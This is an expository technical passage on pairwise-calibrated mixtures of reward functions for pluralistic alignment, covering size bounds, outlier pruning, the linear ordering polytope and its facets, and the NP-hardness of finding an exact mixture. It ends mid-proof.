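In their 2025 paper, Halpern and colleagues call a mixture perfectly pairwise calibrated if $\hat p_{ij} = p_{ij}$ on every pair, and ε-pairwise calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat p_{ij} - p_{ij})^2\right] \leq \varepsilon.$$

The average is over random prompts and, for each prompt, two responses drawn from the language model before reward training. Responses that this model generates often therefore have more weight.

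The square root of $\varepsilon$ is a typical gap between the two fractions, so an error of 0.01 means a typical gap of 0.1. The gap on individual pairs can be much larger. A mixture that is exact on 96% of pairs and off by 0.5 on the other 4% also has an error of 0.01.

The seven annotators from earlier sections show how the error falls as a mixture grows. Here all six pairs count equally:

| | a over b | b over c | a over c | a over d | b over d | c over d | Error | Typical gap |
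|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 5/7 | 5/7 | 3/7 | 5/7 | 1 | 4/7 | | |
| abcd alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.126 | 0.35 |
| abdc (4/7), bcda (3/7) | 4/7 | 1 | 4/7 | 4/7 | 1 | 3/7 | 0.027 | 0.16 |
| abdc (3/7), bcda (2/7), cabd (2/7) | 5/7 | 5/7 | 3/7 | 5/7 | 1 | 4/7 | 0 | 0 |

The first mixture contains only the Kemeny ranking, which has the lowest squared error of any single ranking. Siding with the minority on a pair instead of the majority adds $p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p - 1$ to the squared error, where $p$ is the majority's share. This increase is the majority's margin, and the Kemeny ranking minimises the sum of these margins over the pairs where it sides with the minority. Even finding the best mixture of size one is therefore NP-hard, since it means finding a Kemeny ranking.

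### Why only the order of responses counts

Calibration does not depend on the size of reward gaps. Doubling one member's rewards or adding a constant to them does not affect it. This avoids the problem of comparing different people's scales, but it also means that a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

Users, however, see answers from policies trained on these rewards, and there the gaps do matter. In the idealised training described earlier, a policy that gives either $i$ or $j$ chooses $i$ with probability

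$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \beta\,(r(i) - r(j)) + \log\frac{\pi_0(i)}{\pi_0(j)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability for each response. Suppose two thirds of the weight prefers a to b, every reward gap is 1, and the original model writes both equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the policies that prefer a choose it 73% of the time and the others choose it 27% of the time, so the mixture of policies gives a only 58% of the time. With $\beta = 10$, the figure is 67%, as calibration intends. If the original model writes b a hundred times as often as a, the figure at $\beta = 1$ is about 2%.

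Halpern and colleagues define calibration by the order of the rewards. They considered using these policy probabilities instead, but that would tie the definition to the original model and make it harder to analyse and optimise. Their definition is accurate when training follows the rewards closely.

The definition also assumes that each annotator has a fixed ranking of the responses to every prompt, without ties, and that some available reward function reproduces it.

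### An exact mixture from Carathéodory's theorem

A mixture that gives every annotator their own reward function is perfectly calibrated, but training a language model for each function would be impractical in a large population. Halpern and colleagues also favour small mixtures because extreme personalisation can create echo chambers.

For one prompt with $m$ responses, a much smaller exact mixture always exists. There are $d = m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so we can write each ranking as a list of $d$ zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever the ranking prefers the first response of the pair. The preference fractions are a weighted average of these lists. Carathéodory's theorem states that any weighted average of points in $d$-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most $d + 1$ of those points. Some mixture of at most

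$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2} + 1$$

reward functions is therefore perfectly calibrated. That is 4 for three responses, 46 for ten and 191 for twenty, although ten responses have 3,628,800 possible rankings.

To prove the theorem, we start with a mixture of more than $d + 1$ rankings and look for a change in the weights that sums to zero and preserves every fraction. These requirements are $d + 1$ linear equations with more than $d + 1$ unknowns, so some non-zero change satisfies them. We scale up this change until one weight reaches zero, then drop that ranking. We repeat this until at most $d + 1$ rankings remain.

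For example, take three responses and give all six rankings a weight of 1/6. The rankings abc and cba are opposites, so together they split every pair evenly, as do acb and bca. We can therefore move the weight of acb and bca onto abc and cba without changing any fraction. Doing the same with bac and cab leaves only abc and cba, each with weight 1/2.

Almost every point in the $d$-dimensional set of achievable fractions needs a mixture of $d + 1$ rankings. This is because the mixtures of any $d$ particular rankings fill a region of at most $d - 1$ dimensions, and there are only finitely many ways to choose the rankings. Fractions from a small group of annotators are an exception, since the group's own rankings are always enough.

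This procedure finds the small mixture in polynomial time if we know the annotators' rankings, because each step only requires solving linear equations. If we know only the fractions, we have no mixture to start from, and finding a perfect one is NP-hard.

With many prompts, the bound on the mixture's size is one more than the total number of pairs, as in the earlier case of two responses per prompt. For 40,000 comparisons, the bound is 40,001 reward functions, so an exact mixture is a poor target.

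### A smaller mixture from sampling annotators

An approximate mixture can be much smaller. Pick $k$ annotators at random, allowing repeats, and give each one's reward function a weight of $1/k$. On any pair, the number of chosen annotators who prefer $i$ to $j$ has a binomial distribution. The mixture's fraction therefore equals $p_{ij}$ on average, and its expected squared error is

$$\frac{p_{ij}(1 - p_{ij})}{k} \leq \frac{1}{4k}.$$

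The same limit holds after averaging over all pairs. At least one choice of annotators must do as well as the average choice, so some mixture of $k$ reward functions has an error of at most $1/(4k)$. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, it is enough to have $k = \lceil 1/(4\varepsilon) \rceil$:

| Typical gap | Error ε | Reward functions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 100 |
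| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 2,500 |

These numbers don't depend on how many annotators, prompts or responses there are, just as an opinion poll needs no more people in a large country than in a small one. When there are only a few responses to one prompt, the bound for perfect calibration can be lower than the number sampling needs. With ten responses, perfect calibration needs at most 46 reward functions, while sampling needs 100 for a typical gap of 0.05.

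The bound is also pessimistic because it assumes that annotators split evenly on every pair. If 84% agree on each one, 14 reward functions are enough for an error of 0.01. Choosing the weights freely can also reduce the error. The two-member mixture in the first table has an error of 0.027, whereas the sampling bound for two members is 0.125.

Keeping the error small on every pair at once takes more reward functions. A standard bound on binomial deviations shows that a mixture of 461 sampled annotators' reward functions can match the true fractions to within 0.1 on all 4,950 pairs among 100 responses. An exact mixture might need 4,951 reward functions.

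A random draw of 50 annotators has an expected error of at most 0.005, so by Markov's inequality its error is at most 0.01 at least half the time.

Each sampled annotator must supply a whole reward function, covering every prompt and response. But in a typical dataset, each person has judged only some of the pairs, and the published votes may not show who cast which. The argument proves that a mixture of 25 reward functions exists for an error of 0.01, but it doesn't show how to build that mixture when we have only preference fractions and no annotators to sample.

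### Removing outliers

A calibrated mixture might contain a reward function that most annotators would reject. To measure this, Halpern and colleagues define a disagreement score $\Phi(r)$, the probability that $r$ and a random annotator order a random pair differently. It is the Kemeny score, which the Kemeny ranking minimises, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, Micha describes the goal as a mixture in which no ranking has a much worse Kemeny score than the best possible. The seven annotators' three rankings already meet this goal, with 14, 18 and 15 disagreements against a minimum of 13.

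Let $\Phi_{\min}$ be the lowest score that any reward function can achieve. For a chosen multiple $c > 2$, a member $r$ of an ε-calibrated mixture is an outlier if

$$\Phi(r) > c\,\Phi_{\min} + (c+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

Halpern and colleagues prove that outliers make up at most $1/(c-1)$ of the mixture's weight, and that we can remove them all and still have an error of at most

$$\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{c-1}\right)^2.$$

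The proof is simplest for a perfectly calibrated mixture. Let $r^*$ be the reward function with the lowest disagreement score. Since the mixture has the same fractions as the annotators, $r^*$ disagrees with a random member on a share $\Phi_{\min}$ of pairs on average. By Markov's inequality, the members that disagree with $r^*$ on at least $(c-1)\Phi_{\min}$ of pairs have a total weight of at most $1/(c-1)$. These members include every outlier, because a member's disagreement with the annotators is at most its disagreement with $r^*$ plus $\Phi_{\min}$, so any other member's is below $c\,\Phi_{\min}$. When calibration is only approximate, the mixture's fractions differ from the annotators' by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ on average, and the extra term in the definition of an outlier allows for this.

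The pruning procedure doesn't need $r^*$, and finding it would mean solving a Kemeny problem. Instead, the procedure computes how often each member disagrees with the mixture. It removes members in order, starting with the one that disagrees most often, for as long as the total weight removed stays within $1/(c-1)$, and then rescales the remaining weights. This requires only the mixture and a supply of prompts and responses, with no further votes. Pruning changes no fraction by more than the weight removed.

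This guarantee is rather weak. Suppose a perfect mixture has $\Phi_{\min} = 0.05$ and we set $c = 11$. Outliers are members that disagree with more than 55% of votes. They have at most 10% of the weight, and the typical gap after pruning is at most 0.1. But if the mixture starts with a typical gap of 0.1, the outlier threshold rises above 1, so no member can be an outlier.

Real annotators also disagree too much for the theorem to be very informative. In the four datasets that Halpern and colleagues use, the average share of annotators on the majority side ranges from 63% to 84%. Even the best reward function must therefore disagree with at least 16% of votes, so at $c = 6$ an outlier would have to disagree with more than 96%.

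Pruning can also remove legitimate minority preferences. It removes the most unusual members whether or not they meet the definition of an outlier, and a high disagreement score can reflect either a dangerous view or an uncommon taste. If 10% of annotators consistently like short answers and everyone else likes long ones, pruning removes the reward function for short answers first.

### Different mixtures with the same fractions

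The mixture of all six rankings and its two-member replacement fit the same fractions, but their first choices are very different:

| Mixture | Every pair | a first | b first | c first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rankings, 1/6 each | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| abc and cba, 1/2 each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Both mixtures are perfectly calibrated, but they can lead to different responses for users. Suppose a developer picks a policy at random for each request, according to the weights, and each policy always gives the response with the highest reward. Users then get b a third of the time under the first mixture and never under the second.

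With more responses, the difference can be extreme. Suppose there are 20 responses, including s. In one population, every annotator ranks exactly one response above s, and each of the other 19 is equally likely to be that response. In a second population, 18 out of every 19 annotators rank s first and the rest rank it last. Annotators in both populations rank the remaining responses in random order. In either population, 94.7% of annotators prefer s to any given rival, and every other pair splits evenly. Yet nobody in the first population ranks s first, while 94.7% of the second population does.

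Halpern and colleagues would also like to match the share of annotators who rank each response first in sets of more than two, but they note that pairwise fractions don't contain this information. More computation or more votes of the same kind would not help.

### Asking for a favourite among several responses

One remedy is to ask annotators for their favourite of three or more responses. With three responses, one such question and the pairwise fractions together determine the whole mixture. Annotators who prefer b to c have the ranking abc, bac or bca, and the last two groups have b as their favourite. The share with the ranking abc is therefore $p_{bc}$ minus the share whose favourite is b. The same subtraction gives the shares of the other five rankings.

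With four responses, even complete data on favourites can leave the mixture undetermined. Suppose half of one population ranks the responses abcd and half ranks them badc, while a second population splits evenly between abdc and bacd. Within any subset of the four responses, each response is the favourite of the same share of annotators in both populations. The populations differ in whether the people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d.

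If we only want to predict favourites, we don't need to ask about every possible set. *Tight Bounds for Learning RUMs from Small Slates*, by Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, shows that we can predict the favourites in any larger set if we know them in every set of up to about $C\sqrt{m}$ responses, where the constant $C$ depends on the accuracy we want. (A RUM, or random utility model, is a distribution over rankings, and a slate is a set of options.) If the sets are smaller than some other constant times $\sqrt{m}$, two populations can match on all the data even though one response is almost everyone's favourite in one population and almost nobody's in the other.

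The square root comes from the degree a polynomial needs to approximate a product. For a random annotator and a response $s$, let $x_j$ be 1 if the annotator prefers $s$ to response $j$ and 0 otherwise. The annotator's favourite is $s$ if the product of all the $x_j$ is 1. The share of annotators who choose $s$ from a smaller set is the average of a product of fewer $x_j$. Predicting the share whose favourite is $s$ from choices in small sets therefore means approximating the product of all $m - 1$ variables by a low-degree polynomial, and the degree must be about $\sqrt{m}$.

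This is a lot of data, since twenty responses have 190 pairs but 21,679 sets of two to five responses. Asking only about the largest of these sets isn't enough either. Suppose each of five particular responses is the favourite of a fifth of annotators, who rank the other four last and the remaining 15 in random order in between. In any set of five responses, annotators then choose each one a fifth of the time, as they would if all 20 were equally popular.

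Once we have a mixture with the right first-choice shares, we can make it small by sampling from it. On the order of $m/\delta^2$ rankings are enough to keep the gap in every set's shares below $\delta$. But Chierichetti and colleagues give only exponential-time methods for finding a suitable mixture from the data, and they leave faster methods as an open problem.

### Linking answers from the same person

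Votes are more informative if we know which ones came from the same person. In the population with all six rankings, 1/6 of annotators prefer both a to b and b to c. In the population with only abc and cba, half do. We can detect this difference with two linked votes from each person, but not with single votes from different people.

Shirali and colleagues study linked votes when each person's answers are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model. They want to estimate the average of people's reward functions, which anonymous votes don't determine. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. If members of both groups choose a over b with probability 2/3, the average reward gap between a and b is 0.69. If members of one group choose a with probability 29/30 and members of the other with probability 11/30, the overall fraction is still 2/3, but the average gap is 1.41.

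Asking each person twice distinguishes these cases, because both answers favour option a 44% of the time in the first case and 53% in the second. Shirali and colleagues use such linked votes to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people, and add a correction for this variation to direct preference optimisation. The two votes in the data can concern different prompts, because a trained model predicts how one person would answer any two comparisons.

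Asking each annotator the same question twice would also test an assumption behind calibrated mixtures, which treat any split in the answers as firm disagreement between people. If two thirds of annotators firmly prefer a, both answers favour a 67% of the time, compared with 44% if every annotator independently picks a with probability two thirds each time.

No fixed number of repetitions determines the average exactly. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs, for any number $d$ of repeated comparisons, two populations that give the same distribution of answers but have opposite rankings by average reward. This is possible because the answers to $d$ repetitions determine only the averages of polynomials up to degree $d$ in each person's probability of choosing a, and the reward gap is not a polynomial in that probability.

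At the other extreme, a developer might know every type of annotator and get a vote from each type on every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that a direct method can then learn the best policy for the average reward, but only from pairs on which all types agree. They prove that with more than three types, any loss in a broad class that learns this policy must ignore the other pairs. If ten types each voted at random, they would all agree on only 0.2% of pairs. Training a separate reward model for each type uses every pair, and weighting those models by the size of each type gives a mixture directly, but the developer must train and store all of them.

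A developer who can identify annotators but doesn't know their types can look for similarities between people. *Preference Completion* (2015) assumes that a table of everyone's scores for the items, with a row for each person, has a low rank $r$, which means that $r$ underlying factors explain all the scores. With $d_1$ people and $d_2$ items, about $r(1 + d_2/d_1)$ comparisons per person are then necessary and, up to logarithmic factors, sufficient to learn everyone's preferences. For 10,000 people, 1,000 items and five factors, the number guaranteed to be enough is about 480 comparisons per person, ignoring constants, compared with about 35,000 if we learned each person's preferences separately. This would supply the individual reward functions used in the sampling argument. But the method works best when many people judge the same items, and preference datasets for language models usually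 have only a few votes on each pair of responses.

Assuming a particular form for the mixture might also make it unique. For example, a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models for $m$ responses has $2m - 1$ free parameters. Four responses give 7 parameters and only 6 fractions, so the fractions can't generally determine the mixture. Five give 9 parameters and 10 fractions, which makes uniqueness possible but doesn't prove it. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) notes that researchers did not yet fully understand when Bradley–Terry mixtures are unique, even with exact probabilities and unlimited computing time.

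Some disagreement may not reflect preferences. If annotators must choose one of two responses, an even split could mean that half strongly prefer one and half the other, or that nobody can choose between them and everyone guesses. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that no estimator can distinguish these cases using anonymous two-way votes. A calibrated mixture would include opposing reward functions in both cases. Letting annotators abstain would reveal how many don't have a clear preference, though an abstention could mean either that the responses seem equally good or that the annotator can't compare them.

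## Which preference fractions can a mixture of rankings reproduce?

A perfectly calibrated mixture always exists when the fractions come from people who each rank every response. It may not exist when a developer collects votes one pair at a time, because some tables of fractions match no mixture of rankings, however many rankings it contains. The tables that do match a mixture form a convex region called the linear ordering polytope. The hardness proof of Halpern and colleagues relies on the difficulty of telling whether a table lies inside it.

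### Six corners of a cube

With three responses, a table has three free numbers, so we can treat it as a point $(p_{ab}, p_{ac}, p_{bc})$ in a cube with sides of length 1. A single ranking makes every fraction 0 or 1, which puts it at a corner:

| Ranking | $p_{ab}$ | $p_{ac}$ | $p_{bc}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| acb | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| cab | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cba | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bca | 0 | 0 | 1 |
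| bac | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A mixture's preference fractions are the weighted average of its rankings' corners. *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 70% of people prefer a to b, 80% prefer a to c and 40% prefer b to c. Weights of 0.6 on acb, 0.2 on bca and 0.1 each on abc and bac reproduce all three percentages. The polytope is the set of all such averages, and its vertices are the single rankings. For $m$ responses, the same construction gives a polytope with $m(m-1)/2$ dimensions and $m!$ vertices.

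A cube has eight corners, and two of them are missing from the table. At (1, 0, 1), everyone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. At (0, 1, 0), everyone holds the reverse cycle. Mixtures can't even get close to these corners, because a ranking contains at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, as noted earlier for Kemeny rankings. Averaged over a mixture, this gives

$$p_{ab} + p_{bc} + p_{ca} \leq 2.$$

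The reverse cycle gives $p_{ba} + p_{cb} + p_{ac} \leq 2$. These two inequalities are called the triangle inequalities. Each cuts off a missing corner containing a sixth of the cube's volume, so together they rule out a third of all conceivable tables. The remaining two thirds form a solid with eight triangular faces, like a skewed octahedron, and every point in it is a mixture of rankings.

In the three-annotator cycle, each majority is 2/3, so the total is exactly 2, the largest total any mixture can produce. If each majority were 0.7, the total would be 2.1 and no mixture could reproduce the table. Because the cycle's total is at the limit, only one mixture reproduces it. Every ranking in that mixture must agree with two of the three preferences, which leaves abc, bca and cab, and only equal weights give 2/3 on each pair.

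Longer cycles impose similar limits, but these follow from the triangle inequalities. For four responses, adding $p_{ab} + p_{bc} + p_{ca} \leq 2$ to $p_{ac} + p_{cd} + p_{da} \leq 2$ and cancelling $p_{ca} + p_{ac} = 1$ gives

$$p_{ab} + p_{bc} + p_{cd} + p_{da} \leq 3.$$

Majorities around a cycle of four can therefore be as large as 3/4. The longer inequalities are useful when annotators never compared some of the pairs, such as a with c.

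### How consistent annotators produce impossible fractions

Suppose the rankings abc, bca and cab are equally common, and three different annotators each judge one pair. With probability 8/27, or about 30%, the first prefers a to b, the second prefers b to c and the third prefers c to a. All three fractions around the cycle are then 1, which is a corner of the cube that no mixture of rankings can reproduce. This can happen even though every annotator is consistent, because the three preferences come from different people and nobody holds all of them.

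Halpern and colleagues model a dataset in this way, with a fresh sample of annotators for every pair. If four annotators from this population judge each pair, the three fractions total more than 2 about 39% of the time. Using a hundred annotators per pair instead of four reduces the standard deviation of the total from 0.41 to 0.08, but about half of all large samples still fall outside the polytope because the true table lies on its boundary. Impossible tables are less common when the true table is well inside the polytope. If the population splits evenly on every pair, the table is impossible 25% of the time with one annotator per pair and 15% with four, and the probability goes to zero as the number of annotators grows.

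The problem disappears if the same annotators judge every pair for a prompt and each of them is consistent. Otherwise, a developer has to settle for the closest table that a mixture can produce. In a second example from Aledo and colleagues, 70% prefer b to a, 90% prefer a to c and 80% prefer c to b. These fractions add up to 2.4, but the total for a mixture can be at most 2, so its errors on the three pairs must add up to at least 0.4. Spreading this evenly, about 0.13 per pair, gives the lowest mean squared error, 0.018. The mixture that does this has weights of about 0.43 on acb, 0.33 on bac and 0.23 on cba.

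A table of preference fractions can lie inside the polytope even when individual annotators are inconsistent. If everyone tosses a coin for each comparison, about a quarter of the people who compare every pair among three responses will have cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. But as the number of people grows, the table approaches the centre of the polytope, where every fraction is 1/2.

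Prompts with only two responses never cause this problem, as we saw from the threshold construction for such datasets. When prompts have more responses, the same idea lets us check each prompt separately, as long as reward functions can take any form. For each prompt, we assign each ranking a range of thresholds whose length equals the ranking's weight in that prompt's mixture. Each threshold then gives one ranking per prompt, and together these rankings define a single reward function.

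### The binary choice problem

Economists and psychologists studied these restrictions long before anyone trained a reward model. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, treated a choice as the result of a randomly drawn ranking. The binary choice problem, which Jacob Marschak took up in a 1960 paper, is to determine which pairwise choice probabilities such a random ranking can generate. The rankings may belong to different people, or to one person whose preferences vary from moment to moment. Psychologists use the second reading, described by Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017) in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, to test whether a person whose choices vary from day to day still has consistent preferences each time.

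A random utility model gives each response $i$ a random number $U_i$, its utility to whoever is choosing, and sets $p_{ij}$ to the probability that $U_i > U_j$. If ties have probability zero, each draw of the utilities ranks the responses, so the model gives a distribution over rankings. Conversely, any distribution over rankings gives a random utility model, in which we draw a ranking and let each response's utility be the number of responses below it. Random utility models therefore produce exactly the tables in the linear ordering polytope. Doignon and Rexhep (2015), in *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes*, credit this equivalence to Block and Marschak.

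In general, the utilities can depend on one another in any way. In the Bradley–Terry model, each utility is a fixed quality plus independent noise with the same distribution for every response. The model's fractions always lie in the polytope, but with 20 responses they form only a 19-dimensional surface in a 190-dimensional space. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) point out in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* that no model with independent, identically distributed noise can produce a majority cycle. The difference between two such noise terms is as likely to be positive as negative, so the majority always prefers the response with the higher quality.

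Cycles become possible if the noise differs between responses, as Efron's dice show:

| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| C | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 |

Die A beats die B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability 2/3. Die A is like a response that most people find good and a third find terrible, while die B is like one that everybody finds acceptable.

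However, models that allow majority cycles are harder to fit. Makhijani and Ugander consider models in which each response has a vector of parameters and the preference fraction depends on the difference between two vectors. They prove that if the log-likelihood is concave, the property that makes Bradley–Terry fitting tractable, the model can't produce a majority cycle. The three differences around a cycle of three responses sum to zero, so their average is zero. If each difference gave a majority, concavity would require their average to give one too, but a difference of zero gives exactly 1/2.

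### Where the triangle inequalities stop being enough

Marschak conjectured that the triangle inequalities, together with the requirement that fractions lie between 0 and 1, solve the binary choice problem for any number of responses. Michael Cohen and Jean-Claude Falmagne found a counterexample in 1978. Two years later, T. Dridi proved that the inequalities are sufficient for up to five responses but not for six or more.

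To see how they fail, take six responses in three pairs of partners, $a_1$ with $b_1$, $a_2$ with $b_2$ and $a_3$ with $b_3$. Suppose the votes are as follows:

- Half of annotators prefer each $a_i$ to its partner $b_i$.
- Everyone prefers each $b_i$ to the two a's that aren't its partner.
- All other pairs split evenly.

The fractions around any three of these responses total at most 2, so the table satisfies every triangle inequality. But everyone prefers $b_1$ to $a_2$ and $b_2$ to $a_1$, so an annotator who also preferred $a_1$ to $b_1$ and $a_2$ to $b_2$ would have the cycle $a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2, a_1$, which a ranking cannot contain. Each annotator can therefore prefer at most one of the a's to its partner. This means the shares of annotators who prefer $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ to their partners can total at most 1, but in the table they total 3/2.

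The general inequality, called a 3-fence, also covers tables in which the preferences between non-partners aren't unanimous:

$$\sum_{i} p_{a_i b_i} - \sum_{i \neq j} p_{a_i b_j} \leq 1.$$

The inequality holds for any single ranking. If a ranking puts two of the a's above their partners, it must also put at least one of those a's above the other's partner, because otherwise it would contain a cycle. Two a's above their partners therefore subtract at least 1 from the left side, and three subtract at least 3, so the left side never exceeds 1. Averaging over rankings preserves this bound, so it also holds for mixtures. With only two pairs of partners, the inequality is equivalent to the four-response cycle limit, which follows from the triangle inequalities.

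The counterexample disproves the conjecture, but a mixture can nearly reproduce its fractions. It can come within 1/18 of them on the nine pairs in the inequality and match the other six exactly. The mean squared error over all 15 pairs is then about 0.002, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.04. A developer who accepts approximate calibration would hardly notice this failure. By comparison, the mean squared error at a missing corner of the three-response cube is at least 0.11.

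The triangle inequalities are still a quick test for larger problems. Twenty responses have 2,280 of them, and a single violation proves that no perfectly calibrated mixture exists. With five or fewer responses, passing them all proves that one does exist, but with six or more it does not. Davis-Stober and colleagues describe experiments on human preferences that also used five options, following a 1969 design by Amos Tversky.

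### Counting the facets

A facet is a flat side of a polytope with one dimension fewer than the polytope itself. Any complete list of inequalities needs at least one for each facet. Doignon and Rexhep collect the known counts, and they treat two facets as the same type if relabelling the responses turns one into the other:

| Responses | Rankings | Facets | Types of facet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
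| 3 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 20 | 2 |
| 5 | 120 | 40 | 2 |
| 6 | 720 | 910 | 5 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 87,472 | 27 |
| 8 | 40,320 | at least 488,602,996 | at least 12,231 |

With up to five responses, every facet either keeps a fraction from being negative or comes from a triangle inequality. With six responses, there are 910 facets, of which 30 are the first type and 40 are the second. Another 120 are 3-fences, because there are 20 ways to choose the a's and six ways to assign their partners.

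Mathematicians know many other families of facets. One facet from the Möbius ladder family involves 14 responses and 21 preferences, and no ranking can satisfy more than 17 of those preferences. *Facets of the linear ordering polytope* (2005) derives all the various fence inequalities from one class of weighted graphs. But Davis-Stober and colleagues knew of no complete list of facets for more than seven responses.

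### Why no short list will turn up

We probably can't write out a complete list of inequalities for the polytope in polynomial time, because then P would equal NP. The Kemeny ranking minimises the total margin of the majorities it reverses, which is a linear function of the 0s and 1s that describe a ranking. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its minimum at a vertex, and here every vertex is a ranking. With such a list, a linear program could therefore find a Kemeny ranking in polynomial time, and that problem is NP-hard. Doignon and Rexhep use this argument to explain why finding all the facets looks hopeless.

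Adding variables can shorten the description considerably. Davis-Stober and colleagues represent rankings as paths through a network whose nodes are sets of responses. We can build each ranking from best to worst, so that abc passes through the empty set, {a}, {a, b} and {a, b, c}. A mixture sends each ranking's weight along its path, like water through pipes. The new variables are the amounts on each step, and they satisfy three conditions:

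1. No amount is negative.
2. A total of 1 leaves the empty set.
3. For every set between the empty set and the full one, the amount that arrives equals the amount that leaves.

The fraction $p_{ij}$ is the total amount on the steps that add $j$ to a set already containing $i$. Any amounts that satisfy the three conditions can be split into complete paths, so they always come from some mixture, though not always a unique one. For example, a population split evenly between abcd and badc puts the same amount on every step as one split evenly between abdc and bacd, because all four paths pass through {a, b}.

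The amount on the step that adds c to {a, b} is the share of annotators who rank exactly a and b above c. Block and Marschak had already observed that such shares can't be negative, and Falmagne proved in 1978 that this condition is complete when we know everyone's favourite in every possible set of responses. Pairwise data hide most of these shares, and eliminating the hidden ones produces the complicated facets. The triangle inequality is the simplest example. Let $f_a$, $f_b$ and $f_c$ be the shares whose favourite among three responses is a, b or c. Anyone whose favourite is a prefers it to c, so $f_a \leq p_{ac}$. In the same way, $f_b \leq p_{ba}$ and $f_c \leq p_{cb}$. The favourites total 1, so

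$$p_{ac} + p_{ba} + p_{cb} \geq 1,$$

which is the same as $p_{ab} + p_{bc} + p_{ca} \leq 2$.

The network formulation has $m\,2^{m-1}$ inequalities, one for each step. For five responses this is 80, twice the number of facets. For eight responses it is 1,024, compared with at least 488 million facets. A linear program over the network can decide exactly whether a table lies in the polytope. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) builds fast tests of random utility on the same representation. But the number of inequalities still grows exponentially, reaching about 10.5 million for 20 responses.

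No cleverer choice of extra variables can avoid exponential growth. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Polytopes in Combinatorial Optimization* (2011) proved that the cut polytope, which comes from the MAX CUT problem, needs exponentially many inequalities in every such reformulation. Maksimenko showed in 2017 that the same polytope, in different coordinates, is a face of the linear ordering polytope for about twice as many responses. Any reformulation of a polytope also describes its faces, so Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that $m$ responses require at least

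$$\left(\tfrac{3}{2}\right)^{\lfloor m/2 \rfloor}$$

inequalities. The bound is only 58 for 20 responses but about 640 million for 100. It also applies to lists without extra variables, and it holds even if P = NP.

A polytope can be easy to work with even if describing it takes a long list of inequalities. In 1965, Jack Edmonds gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best way to pair up the vertices of a graph. Thomas Rothvoss later proved that the polytope of such pairings needs exponentially many inequalities, even with extra variables. An algorithm can avoid writing out the list if it has a fast method for finding a violated inequality when one exists. Ruling out such a method for the linear ordering polytope takes a separate argument.

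## Why is finding a perfectly calibrated mixture NP-hard?

Halpern and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated mixture for a single prompt with $m$ responses. The algorithm's input is the true preference fraction for every pair of responses, each written as two whole numbers in binary, and its running time must be polynomial in the length of this input.

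Finding a perfectly calibrated mixture is NP-hard in this setting even though no pair is missing and there is no sampling error. A perfect mixture exists because the fractions come from a population of consistent annotators. By Carathéodory's bound, it needs at most $d + 1$ reward functions, where $d = m(m-1)/2$ is the number of pairs. Anyone can check a proposed mixture by adding up weights.

The proof is a reduction from minimum feedback arc set, the problem of ordering a graph's vertices with as few backward arrows as possible. A fast algorithm for finding mixtures would give a fast test of whether a table of fractions lies in the linear ordering polytope. With that test, we could quickly minimise any linear function over the polytope, including the number of backward arrows.

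### A fast finder gives a fast test

The algorithm in the theorem only has to handle tables that some population could produce. On any other table, it might return nonsense or run forever, so it doesn't directly solve the membership problem, which asks whether a given table lies in the polytope. But we can use it to build a test for membership.

Suppose the algorithm takes at most $T$ steps on any possible table of a given size, where $T$ is polynomial in that size. To test an arbitrary table, we run the algorithm for at most $T$ steps. If it returns a mixture, then for every pair we add up the weights of the reward functions that prefer $i$ to $j$ and compare the total with $p_{ij}$. We accept the table if every pair matches and reject it otherwise.

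The check accepts exactly the tables inside the polytope, because the algorithm returns a correct mixture for each of these within the time limit, and no mixture reproduces a table outside. For example, if three responses have majorities of 0.7 around a cycle, the algorithm might return abc, bca and cab with equal weights. These give 2/3 on each pair rather than 0.7, so we reject the table. The check is also fast, since a mixture written in $T$ steps can't be much longer than $T$ symbols.

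If the test is NP-hard, finding a mixture is therefore NP-hard too. Halpern and colleagues prove the result for the test.

### From yes-or-no answers to an optimum

The next step uses a theorem by Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver. Let $K$ be a convex set in $d$ dimensions that contains a ball of radius $r$ and lies inside a ball of radius $R$ with the same known centre. Suppose a membership oracle tells us whether any given point lies in $K$. For any linear function $f$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, we can then find a point $z$ in $K$ with

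$$f(z) \leq \min_K f + \varepsilon\left(\max_K f - \min_K f\right)$$

in time polynomial in $d$, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, $\log(R/r)$ and the number of bits in the coefficients of $f$.

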